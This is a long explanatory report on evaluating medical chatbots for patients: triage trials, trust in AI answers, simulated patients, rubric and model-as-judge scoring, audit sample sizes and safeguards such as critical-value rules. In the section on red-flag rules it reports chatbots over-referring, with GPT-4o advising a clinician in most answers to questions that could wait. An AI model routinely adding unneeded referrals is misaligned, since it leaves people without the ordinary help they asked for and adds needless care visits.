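In an earlier German experiment, participants read a tool's advice without typing anything into it themselves. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people in March 2024 to judge how urgently a patient needed care, then to judge the case again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada. The 27 cases came from the group's earlier set of Reddit posts, and ChatGPT had received the full text of each.

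| Correct triage | Before advice | After advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT group | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada group | 53.2% | 64.5% |

ChatGPT's answers did not help, even though no user had left anything out. One possible reason is that the advice was no better than people's own judgement. The chatbots the group tested in 2023, for example, almost never recommended self-care. Ada had triaged 19 of these 27 cases correctly (70%) in earlier work. If it was as accurate this time, participants gained about two-thirds of the improvement they would have got by always following its advice.

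The comparison favours Ada somewhat. The researchers chose it because it had been one of the best symptom checkers in previous audits. Three of the researchers also entered the cases, so Ada may have received better information than patients would give it. Still, the experiment shows that laypeople can make better decisions with a tool's advice, so the Oxford result does not mean that people are incapable of using medical software.

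Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two tools. Some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information or criticised generic answers. When a tool's recommendation conflicted with other information, people tended to decide that the problem was more urgent and see a doctor. Most used the tools to gather and narrow down information but made the final decision themselves.

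### Trust in inaccurate answers

People may also follow bad advice because they cannot tell that it is bad. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a 2024 preprint of a study that NEJM AI published in 2025, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a language model answer 150 patient questions from an American telemedicine site. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 laypeople then evaluated a selection of these answers and answers that doctors had written on the site.

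When asked whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, participants were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. They were about equally confident when right and when wrong. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were just as inclined to follow them. In some cases, doing so would have meant taking potentially harmful advice or seeking care they did not need.

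"Low accuracy" includes answers that most of the physicians marked "maybe", so not all of them were clearly wrong. The AI answers averaged about 40 words, much shorter than a typical reply from a current chatbot, and participants were judging advice for strangers. A longer answer might give readers more chances to notice a mistake, or it might look more authoritative.

These results are consistent with the Oxford trial, where users often ignored correct suggestions, because people who cannot tell good medical answers from bad ones will accept some bad answers and reject some good ones. Oxford participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better at choosing care and worse at naming conditions. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what users decide.

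### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often cite medical licensing exam scores as evidence of what a model can do. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on those questions with its users' scores on the scenarios. The models nearly always scored higher. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

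An exam question supplies the relevant facts and usually a list of possible answers. The model does not have to find out what is missing, and nobody has to understand its reply. Exams therefore do not test the two steps where the Oxford participants lost most of the accuracy.

The exam scores also did not predict which scenarios users would find hardest, though this evidence is weaker. Some scenarios had very few matching questions, including six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage, so chance alone could have changed those scores a lot.

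Simulated patients should in principle do better, because they hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it to use simple language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. GPT-4o consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario.

| Correct answers | Simulated patients | People using the same models |
| --- | --- | --- |
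| Relevant condition | 60.7% | at most 34.5% |
| Level of care | 57.3% | at most 44.2% |

The simulated patients also varied far less than real users given the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

The simulated patients' results only roughly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. With GPT-4o, real users scored about 10 points higher at choosing care on scenarios where simulated patients scored 30 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores showed no visible relationship, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule one out.

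The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made the AI systems look more successful than they were with real people. Tests with simulated patients can still reveal that a chatbot fails to ask an important question, but a good score on them is much weaker evidence of how well real patients would do.

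### Old models and invented symptoms

The Oxford trial's models were old by the time the results appeared in February 2026, almost a year and a half after data collection ended. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers responds that triage studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. They may remain, but triage tests like Mount Sinai's involve no lay users. Such tests can show that a newer model still gives poor advice, but not how much less accurate people using the model are than the model alone.

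The participants were also acting, for £2.25, and a wrong answer could not harm them. Real patients might do better, because someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and can answer follow-up questions that the scenario does not cover. They might also do worse, because the participants had a written summary of the important facts, whereas a patient has to work out which of the past month's aches are relevant, perhaps while frightened or in pain. The trial cannot show which effect is larger.

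### Newer models and real patients

The largest recent study with real symptoms is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). It recruited Fitbit app users between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, much as consumer chatbots do. The other four were instructed to question the user, either with standard medical history questions or with questions the model chose. A total of 13,917 people completed a conversation.

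The researchers compared the chatbot's list of up to five possible diagnoses with what a clinician had told the participant. The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The list included a correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases when the chatbot asked standard questions and 72.1% when it asked its own, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that part of the loss in the Oxford trial is avoidable, because the chatbot can ask for facts that users would not volunteer.

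Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what people understood from it or did next, so their accuracy figures, though much higher, aren't directly comparable with the Oxford users' 34.5%. The closest Oxford figure is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, but those conversations covered different cases. The Breda study also had no group without AI, and only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis. Some of them had received it before the conversation, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms.

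Newer consumer models do ask questions, but they often give advice before the patient answers. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on July 28, 2026, using four invented patients whose opening messages were vague and misspelled. The first reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in eight of the 12 conversations, and it gave self-care advice in nine.

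One patient first said they were throwing up and that it might be food poisoning. None of the three models asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines in its first reply. The patient later said they had diabetes, had skipped insulin and were breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis. The models in the Mount Sinai replication reliably recognised this emergency when the prompt contained the lab values, but a patient who thinks it is food poisoning may never give the model that information.

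When Hua and colleagues gave the opening message to GPT-5.5 Instant in the ChatGPT app, it asked about major medical conditions only at the end of its reply, after advice on sipping fluids and eating bland food and a list of warning signs. A patient who felt ill could easily have stopped reading before then. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that early advice is not always unsafe. All three models started with emergency warnings when the patient complained of chest pain, but the risk is greater when the first message sounds harmless.

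The test ran each model on each case only once under ordinary conditions, and the patients followed a script, so it shows how current models open a conversation but not how people respond. A trial in China may help to show that. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it compared AI assistance with ordinary internet searches in 6,360 participants between April and July 2025. Its results do not appear to have been published yet, and by the time they are, its models will also be more than a year old.

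### The same losses with a lab report

No published trial seems to have tested whether a chatbot helps people make better decisions about their lab results. The nearest evidence comes from radiology. In Alarifi and colleagues' trial, volunteers read a simplified MRI report but could not ask questions about it. Another study, described in RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, also used online volunteers and told them to imagine they were patients. Everyone received the same reports, which made the comparison fair but left out what patients know about their own health.

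Pasting a lab report should prevent some of the omissions in the Oxford trial. The chatbot gets the exact values, and usually the units and reference ranges, without relying on the patient to choose which results matter. This helps less if the patient pastes only the flagged results, because the normal results may help explain the flagged ones.

The chatbot usually still lacks information about the patient's medicines, symptoms and earlier results. High carbon dioxide like Judith Miller's, for instance, can be caused by vomiting or some diuretics (drugs that make the body lose water and salt). Connected medical records can supply some of this information, but not a symptom that began yesterday or a supplement the patient never mentioned to a doctor.

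Patients could learn to write fuller messages, but they cannot be expected to mention a medicine they don't know affects the result. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, therefore puts the responsibility on chatbots to ask for information that patients may not realise is relevant. Breda and colleagues' results suggest that asking would help, at least with symptoms.

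Even when patients paste in the full lab report, they can lose information between reading the chatbot's reply and deciding what to do. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a patient that their slightly high potassium could be caused by kidney disease, a blood pressure drug or blood cells that burst in the sample tube, and recommends a prompt repeat test. The patient may panic if they remember only kidney disease, or skip the repeat test if they remember only the burst cells. In both cases, the reply would still get full marks in an audit that scored only what the chatbot wrote.

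## How to audit a chatbot that interprets results

Auditors can reuse much of the symptom checker method, including the vignettes and the way of counting errors. But a chatbot generates a new answer every time, so the advice can vary by run, product and date. Someone also has to decide what each answer recommends. The chatbot may also draw on earlier conversations and connected medical records, which vignette audits of symptom checkers did not have to consider.

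| Part of the audit | For a chatbot | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases at every urgency level | Keep | The overall score depends on the mix of cases |
| Independent reference answers, set before testing | Keep | Nobody can adjust the standard to suit the answers |
| Separate under-triage and over-triage rates | Keep | A single accuracy figure can conceal missed emergencies |
| One entry per case | Change to several runs | Answers to the same question vary |
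| Fixed output | Change to scored free text | Chatbots often give conditional advice |
| One score per tool | Change to one score per model, access mode and date | Products with the same name can answer differently |
| Several turns | Add | The chatbot may need to ask for missing facts |
| Memory | Add | Earlier conversations can influence an answer |
| Connected records | Add | Records may supply useful facts or outdated ones |
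| Silent model updates | Add | The product may change without notice |

A symptom checker that follows fixed rules should give the same advice whenever someone enters the same answers, but a chatbot may not. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots in July 2026 by asking each the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice, about ten days apart. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1.

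The researchers could see only the model name on the screen, so they could not tell whether the differences were random or came from a change to the product between rounds. Companies don't announce many of their updates, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so an audit may not describe the product with the same name a month later.

### The same question through different access modes

An access mode is how someone reaches a model, such as through the consumer app, its health section or the developer interface (API). Researchers often use the API because they can send it thousands of prompts automatically, but patients use the app.

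Pu and colleagues compared chatbot answers to 50 questions from an online medical consultation site. For GPT-5.3 Instant, they compared the API, ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT's health section (42 questions only). For GPT-5.4, which could search the web and had extended thinking switched on, they compared the API and ordinary ChatGPT. They did three runs per route, each in a new conversation with no memory, connected records or custom instructions. They collected the health section's answers in August 2026 and all the others in April.

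| Average across questions | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, health section | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Asked for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Included "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10% | 6% | 1% | 42% | 25% |
| Clinical concepts added to the question | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

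With GPT-5.3, the app's answers were longer and easier to read than the API's, and they asked for information more often. With GPT-5.4, the app's answers were still slightly longer, but they were harder to read and asked for information less often. Some of the differences changed direction between models, so an auditor cannot correct an API result with a fixed adjustment.

The web sources varied even more. When GPT-5.4 answered the same question twice through the same route, the two answers shared on average only 17% to 18% of the web pages they cited. The overlap fell to 11% when the two answers came through different routes. Checking the sources behind one answer therefore covers few of the pages that another patient would see.

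The medical content differed much less by route. On average, GPT-5.3's answers through ChatGPT and through the API shared 61.5% of the clinical concepts they added, compared with 65.3% for repeated answers through the same route. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 58.6% and 61.9%. The levels of care the answers mentioned did not differ significantly by route.

This is only partly reassuring, because Pu and colleagues recorded which levels of care an answer mentioned but not which one it recommended, and they did not rate whether the advice was correct. An answer that recommends rest, with the emergency department as a fallback, would be recorded the same way as one that recommends the emergency department now and rest later.

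A larger comparison did find a difference in accuracy. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to the websites and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks, none designed to test advice to patients. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The researchers tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by changing the API's settings and adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions, but this did not reliably close the gap. Companies generally do not reveal exactly which model answers each chat, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

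Pu and colleagues kept their accounts empty, whereas a regular user may have months of stored conversations and connected medical records. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a man's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care when he had a blood clot in the lungs. An outside auditor with only API access could not test whether personalisation had contributed to such an answer, because they could not recreate a regular user's stored conversations and connected records.

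They therefore want regulators to require companies to let researchers test the consumer product at scale, with the settings patients use. Otherwise, they argue, only the companies could assess it properly. In the meantime, Wang and colleagues have released a program that submits prompts through the chatbots' websites. It makes the consumer product easier to test but does not let auditors control the model version.

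### Scoring free text with a rubric

An auditor can match a free-text answer to an urgency level, or score it against a rubric, which is a list of things the answer should and should not contain. The best-known example of a rubric-based test is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of criteria. An answer earns 7 points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

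An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total, so good content can offset a dangerous mistake. Suppose a rubric for a potassium level of 6.8 millimoles per litre awards 7 points for advising immediate care, 5 for asking about medicines and 3 for explaining that burst blood cells can raise the reading. It deducts 8 for suggesting a salt substitute made from potassium. An answer that does all four earns 7 of 15 points, or 47%. An answer that only advises immediate care is incomplete but not dangerous, and it also earns 47%. An audit should therefore report serious errors separately from the total.

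Agnoli and colleagues did this for Google's AI Overviews, which they tested with 3,611 HealthBench questions from September 16 to 18, 2026. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Their completeness score (21.6%) was much lower than their accuracy score (54.2%), so they lost many points for omissions. Where the rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it, so checking the citations doesn't show whether the advice is accurate.

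Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the answer-criterion pairs. The rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30.0% for those about seeking more context, both of which are important for lab results. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so a few unusually strict physicians do not explain the disagreement.

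Missing information or ambiguous wording in a conversation raised the odds of disagreement about two and a half times, but genuine medical uncertainty did not raise them. Stating the values, units, ranges and history clearly might therefore make grading more consistent, though probably only modestly, since this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The rubric also has to be specific. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark for Chinese medical models, physicians' disagreements often involved answers that were plausible overall but did not spell out points such as emergency thresholds or follow-up plans. A rubric for lab results should specify, for example, whether an answer can simply say "get help if you feel worse" or must name the warning symptoms.

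OpenAI has since published a successor for clinicians' questions, *HealthBench Professional*. It uses rubrics that at least three physicians wrote and revised, and it deliberately includes tasks that are difficult for OpenAI's current models. Its scores therefore indicate little about how well a chatbot explains an ordinary blood test to a patient.

### Using a model as the judge

Agnoli and colleagues used a language model to check answers against the 41,180 criteria in their rubrics, which were far too many to check by hand. HealthBench's standard judge is GPT-4.1, which labels each criterion as met or unmet. Researchers compare its labels with physicians' using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in Borgohain and Mariathas' data as met, so a judge that marked every criterion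 as met would score about 0.44.

Agnoli and colleagues found that, in a sample of 3,000 graded examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians' decisions, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another. By this measure, the model is about as good a judge as another physician. That is a modest standard, because the physicians often disagreed with one another.

How often models agree with experts varies by task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose agreement rates it compared, models agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In ten studies that corrected for chance agreement, the median kappa was 0.78. The rate can also change a lot depending on how agreement is defined. In one study, the model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

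Good agreement also does not guarantee that two judges will give similar scores. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, three models agreed well with physicians on individual criteria, but the physicians' overall scores were about 7 points higher. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma-4-31B as the judge. Gemma's scores for an OpenAI model were higher than those OpenAI had reported, by 6.9 points on the full HealthBench and 11.6 points on its hard version. Yet Gemma agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. A five-point difference between two chatbots therefore means little if different models judged them.

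A judge may also have the same weaknesses as the chatbot it is grading, especially if the same company made both. Li and colleagues found that 90 of the 134 studies used OpenAI models as judges, and they warn that a GPT model may miss errors that GPT models tend to make. Judges can also give inaccurate answers high scores because they are fluently written. An audit of ChatGPT should therefore include a judge from another company, and physicians should check every answer that either judge marks as under-triage, along with a random sample of the rest.

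The physicians need to judge what the chatbot recommended separately from what it should have recommended. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication of the ChatGPT Health test, the two AI judges disagreed about the urgency recommended in 11.5% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages. A physician then reviewed 15 contested answers. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the chatbot had recommended, but the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the accepted range for only six. The sample was deliberately difficult, but it suggests that some apparent chatbot errors are disagreements among clinicians about the reference answer.

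### How many cases are enough

An audit with no missed emergencies may still have tested too few to show that a chatbot is safe. If a chatbot misses a proportion p of emergencies, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health gave 128 answers about textbook emergencies and under-triaged none. If those were 128 independent cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, by an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

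The 128 answers came from only four scenarios, though, each with 32 similar prompts. If all the prompts for a scenario always got the same result, the test had just four independent cases, and the upper limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. (The rule of three is too rough for such a small number and would give 75%.)

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The design effect measures how much information an audit loses because its cases resemble one another:

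Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Effective number of cases = n ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of answers per scenario. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if answers about the same scenario are no more alike than answers about different scenarios, and 1 if all answers about the same scenario are identical. The table applies the formula to the 128 answers, with m = 32.

| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number of cases | Upper limit on the miss rate |
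| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 128 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 31 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 8 | 32% |
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 53% |

The 128 answers all had the same outcome, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation, but the same test's other two emergencies allow a rough estimate. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, which implies a correlation of about 0.67. With that value, the upper limit for the textbook emergencies would be about 40%. An estimate from two scenarios is very uncertain, but it suggests that 2.3% is much too optimistic. These limits apply only to emergencies as typical as the four textbook ones.

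Sixty different emergencies without a miss would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 5%, and 300 would put it at 1%. Repeating the same cases adds much less information than testing new ones. If an auditor ran each of the 60 cases three times and the correlation between answers to the same case was 0.67, the 180 answers would contain about as much information as 77 independent cases. Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show how consistent the advice is.

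Comparisons between chatbots have the same problem. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* tested answers to parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency. It put 44 questions to each of five chatbots, so the sample is smaller than the 220 answers may suggest. The share of safe answers ranged from 86.4% to 95.5% across the chatbots, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper is right that this does not show the chatbots are equally safe.

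An auditor can account for similar cases by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers when calculating uncertainty, as Wang and colleagues did for consistency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have not yet made this correction, so some of the differences they found between answer formats may be less certain than reported.

### A protocol for lab results

The protocol below combines ideas from existing studies. It is not an established standard, and its numbers are suggestions. It starts with 60 different lab reports at each of five levels of urgency: no action, a routine repeat test, an appointment within weeks, same-day care, and emergency care now. The same-day level avoids the scoring problem that Fraile Navarro and colleagues encountered. The no-action group should include healthy people with a trivial flagged result, because every case in Ulutaş and Pekmezci's laboratory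 test had a diagnosis. Before testing begins, at least three clinicians should independently set the reference answers, accepting a range of answers where they reasonably disagree.

Each lab report needs two versions, one with only the values, units and printed ranges, and one that also includes the patient's symptoms, medicines and earlier results. Ramaswamy and colleagues' paired vignettes showed that extra data can change the advice. The added facts will sometimes change the right answer too.

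If the chatbot asks a question, the auditor should reply from a prepared script. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this the most important experiment missing from the field. A script is also more predictable than an AI-simulated patient, and simulated patients did not reflect real users well in the Oxford trial.

An audit can use values close to the limits of the reference range to test whether a chatbot uses the range on the report or supplies its own. For *ChatGPT and reference intervals* (2025), Meyer, Schömig and Streichert sent 726,000 requests for reference ranges to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. When they repeated a request, the upper limit typically varied by about 16% and the lower limit by about 27% (median coefficients of variation). With that much variation, a value 5% above the true upper limit could look abnormal in one conversation and normal in the next. The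 newer models were more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and current ones may be better still.

The models also made mistakes with units. One answer gave the range for haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as 0.36% to 0.45% instead of 36% to 45%. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, describes another common mistake, in which a model puts a creatinine of 134 micromoles per litre into a formula that expects milligrams per decilitre. The correct input is 1.52, so the model's value would be 88 times too high.

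The table gives examples of such tests. Clinicians would need to confirm the expected answers.

| What the auditor enters | Expected answer | Study behind the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creatinine of 1.00 mg/dL, inside the printed range, with no history | Within range, but ask about earlier results | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
| The same result, with 0.70 two days earlier | Contact a clinician the same day | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
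| Potassium of 5.0 and then 5.2 mmol/L, with a printed limit of 5.1 | Nearly the same advice, with no urgency | Meyer and colleagues |
| Potassium of 6.8 mmol/L | Emergency care now | He and colleagues |
| Creatinine of 1.52 mg/dL and then 134 µmol/L | The same advice for both | *From Scores to Steps* |
| Vitamin D of 25 ng/mL and then 25 nmol/L | Usually adequate, then deficient | *From Scores to Steps* |

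Auditors should also submit some of the reports as phone photos, since reading errors were common in Shang and colleagues' image tests. After the chatbot gives its advice, auditors can ask it to list the values it read. This helps separate reading errors from interpretation errors, and asking afterwards avoids influencing the advice.

Testing 300 reports in two versions, three times each, takes 1,800 conversations per product. Wang and colleagues limited their program to 150 prompts every three hours. At that pace, the opening messages alone would take 36 hours. The auditor should start a new conversation in the consumer app for each run and test competing products over the same days. The published results should include the date, country, access mode, settings and model name shown on the screen. Repeating a small, unpublished set of cases every month would help detect unannounced updates.

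The main test should use empty accounts, because memory could affect the results unpredictably. A smaller test can cover memory and connected records, which Pu and colleagues left out. For example, one account might have a record that still lists a drug the patient has stopped taking, and another an old conversation in which the user said they hated hospitals.

The final stage needs real users, because people in the Oxford trial did much worse than the chatbots they were using. Researchers would randomly assign patients with recent results to use either a chatbot or their usual sources. If 43% of the comparison group chose the right level of care, as in Oxford, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53%. It would need more if many participants interpreted the same report, because of the design effect.

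Auditors should measure understanding, worry and intended action separately. In Alarifi and colleagues' trial of simplified MRI reports, understanding improved slightly while anxiety stayed the same. Worry is common enough to measure. *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 16.5% of patients with abnormal results became more worried after reading them before hearing from a clinician. The aim should be worry that suits the result, since someone with a potassium of 6.8 should be worried.

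Not every study measures these outcomes. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* describes a lab results assistant that 131 adults tried and gave an average usability score of 81 out of 100. Of these adults, 76.9% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Those ratings don't measure whether they understood their results or made a sensible plan. A trial should also contact participants a few weeks later to find out whether they had the repeat test or saw a doctor.

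## Safeguards in the product and around it

An audit can show that a chatbot misses emergencies or alarms healthy people, but it doesn't prevent those errors or limit the harm. Companies can build rules into the product, hospitals can change what the patient portal shows, clinicians can check answers, and patients can learn to use chatbots better. Few researchers have tested these safeguards on chatbots that interpret lab results, so most of the evidence comes from symptom checkers, laboratory practice and experiments with hypothetical lab results.

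### Red-flag rules and required questions

In medicine, a red flag is a symptom, such as chest pain with breathlessness, that calls for urgent care whatever its cause. The term is unrelated to the flag beside a lab value. A symptom checker can ask every user about red flags and send anyone who has one to an emergency department. In Brown's 2025 audit, the opening page of NHS 111 online identified three of the five emergencies.

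A fixed rule gives the same advice every time, but it causes over-triage. Suppose a rule catches 95% of emergencies and also sends 10% of other users to hospital. If 0.5% of home users have an emergency, as Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume, then 50 of 10,000 users have one. The rule sends about 48 of them to hospital, along with 995 people who did not need to go, or about 21 false alarms for each emergency caught. Looser rules miss more emergencies. Between 2015 and 2020, symptom checkers sent far fewer non-emergency cases to emergency care, but the share of emergencies they missed doubled.

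A chatbot company could run such rules in a separate program that shows a fixed warning however the model words its answer. The program would still depend on what the patient mentions. In Hua and colleagues' test, the patient who suspected food poisoning didn't mention having diabetes or skipping insulin until after the first message, so a rule about those facts could not have applied to that message.

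Required questions could fill that gap. In Breda and colleagues' randomized study, the versions of Google's chatbot that questioned users were better at listing the right diagnosis than the version that let users lead. A chatbot interpreting a lab report could always ask how the patient feels now, which medicines they take and whether they have an earlier result. The study tested diagnosis from symptoms, though, so a benefit for lab results is likely but not certain.

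Broad red-flag rules could worsen chatbots' existing over-triage. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) put 227 patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 on July 5, 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional, in some cases only if symptoms continued. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions.

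In the study by Reis and colleagues, 77 of the questions described problems that could wait or that patients could treat themselves. GPT-4o recommended seeing a clinician, without conditions, in 88% of all its answers. At least about 50 of those 77 questions (65%) therefore got that recommendation, even if the other 27 or so answers were all to questions in this group. The study left out questions that relied on lab reports, so the rate for those may differ. A narrow rule for a few dangerous combinations would add less over-triage than a long list of worrying symptoms.

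### Critical values

Critical values are in effect a red-flag rule for lab results. Laboratory staff report them to the clinician immediately, but the clinician still has to reach the patient.

A chatbot could use the same thresholds to warn the patient directly. A program would compare each value and its unit with the list. If the value was critical, the program would show an instruction to get emergency care above the model's explanation. This would keep the model from playing down the danger, as GPT-4 did with critically low iron. The patient could also learn of the danger this way if they missed the clinician's call.

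The program would need the right number, but the models Shang and colleagues tested often misread or missed values in images. Blood cells that burst in the tube would cause some false potassium alarms, although a dangerous-looking result needs a prompt repeat test anyway.

Thresholds for single values also miss dangerous changes, such as a rapid rise in creatinine within the normal range, and dangerous combinations of findings, as in the asthma case from the ChatGPT Health test. A chatbot should therefore never treat results as safe just because no value is critical. Nobody appears to have published a test of critical-value rules in a consumer chatbot, though such rules would be fairly simple to build and audit.

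### How the portal displays results

Most flagged results are far from critical, and the usual problem is that they alarm patients needlessly. In *Graphics help patients distinguish between urgent and non-urgent deviations*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues tested whether a better display would help. In May 2016 they asked 1,620 American adults to imagine opening their lab results in a portal. Some saw an ordinary table, while others saw each value on a number line with either a plain green normal range, coloured blocks with labels such as "borderline high", or a gradual change of colour.

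Each person saw a mildly abnormal result and then a much worse one. Over 56% of people who saw a table gave the same urgency rating to levels of 80 and 360 for the liver enzyme ALT. Most people who saw a number line rated the higher level as more urgent.

In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) reported on another group from the same survey, who saw the plain number line with an extra mark outside the normal range, labelled "many doctors are not concerned until here". The table below combines the two papers and shows how many people would have asked for the first available appointment or gone to a doctor or hospital even sooner.

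| Display | ALT of 80 U/L | Creatinine of 2.2 mg/dL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table | 73% | 65% |
| Plain number line | 56% | 57% |
| Number line with coloured blocks | 58% | 54% |
| Number line with colour gradient | 48% | 52% |
| Plain number line with "not concerned until here" mark | 35% | 35% |

The mark made little difference for a slightly low platelet count. With the mark, 44% still wanted urgent care, compared with 50% with the plain line. The mark did not make the much worse results seem significantly less urgent.

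These are large effects for a small change, but the creatinine example shows how the mark could mislead. The researchers put the mark at 3.0, but the usual upper limit is about 1.3, and many doctors would want to see a patient promptly if a level of 2.2 was new. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may disagree about such thresholds and that the right one depends on the patient. Someone with long-standing kidney disease might safely wait with a result that should send another person to a doctor within a day.

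*Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies published up to April 2026, only about a third of which measured understanding or behaviour objectively. In one experiment with 1,817 adults, just 51% noticed that an HbA1c of 8.4% in a results table was above the printed range. The table didn't mark results as high or low because it copied a real hospital portal that left those marks out, according to *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients’ Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results*.

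Graphics do not always help. In one study, older adults understood their results better with verbal explanations or video than with graphics, which made low-risk results seem more serious. Another study tested three displays on 20 kidney transplant patients and found no significant difference in how accurately they judged their results. *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results* reports that 65% of these patients underestimated the need for action at least once. Of 24 people shown a graph with an out-of-range potassium level, only two said they would seek urgent follow-up. The evidence that displays calm people about mild results is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people act on serious ones.

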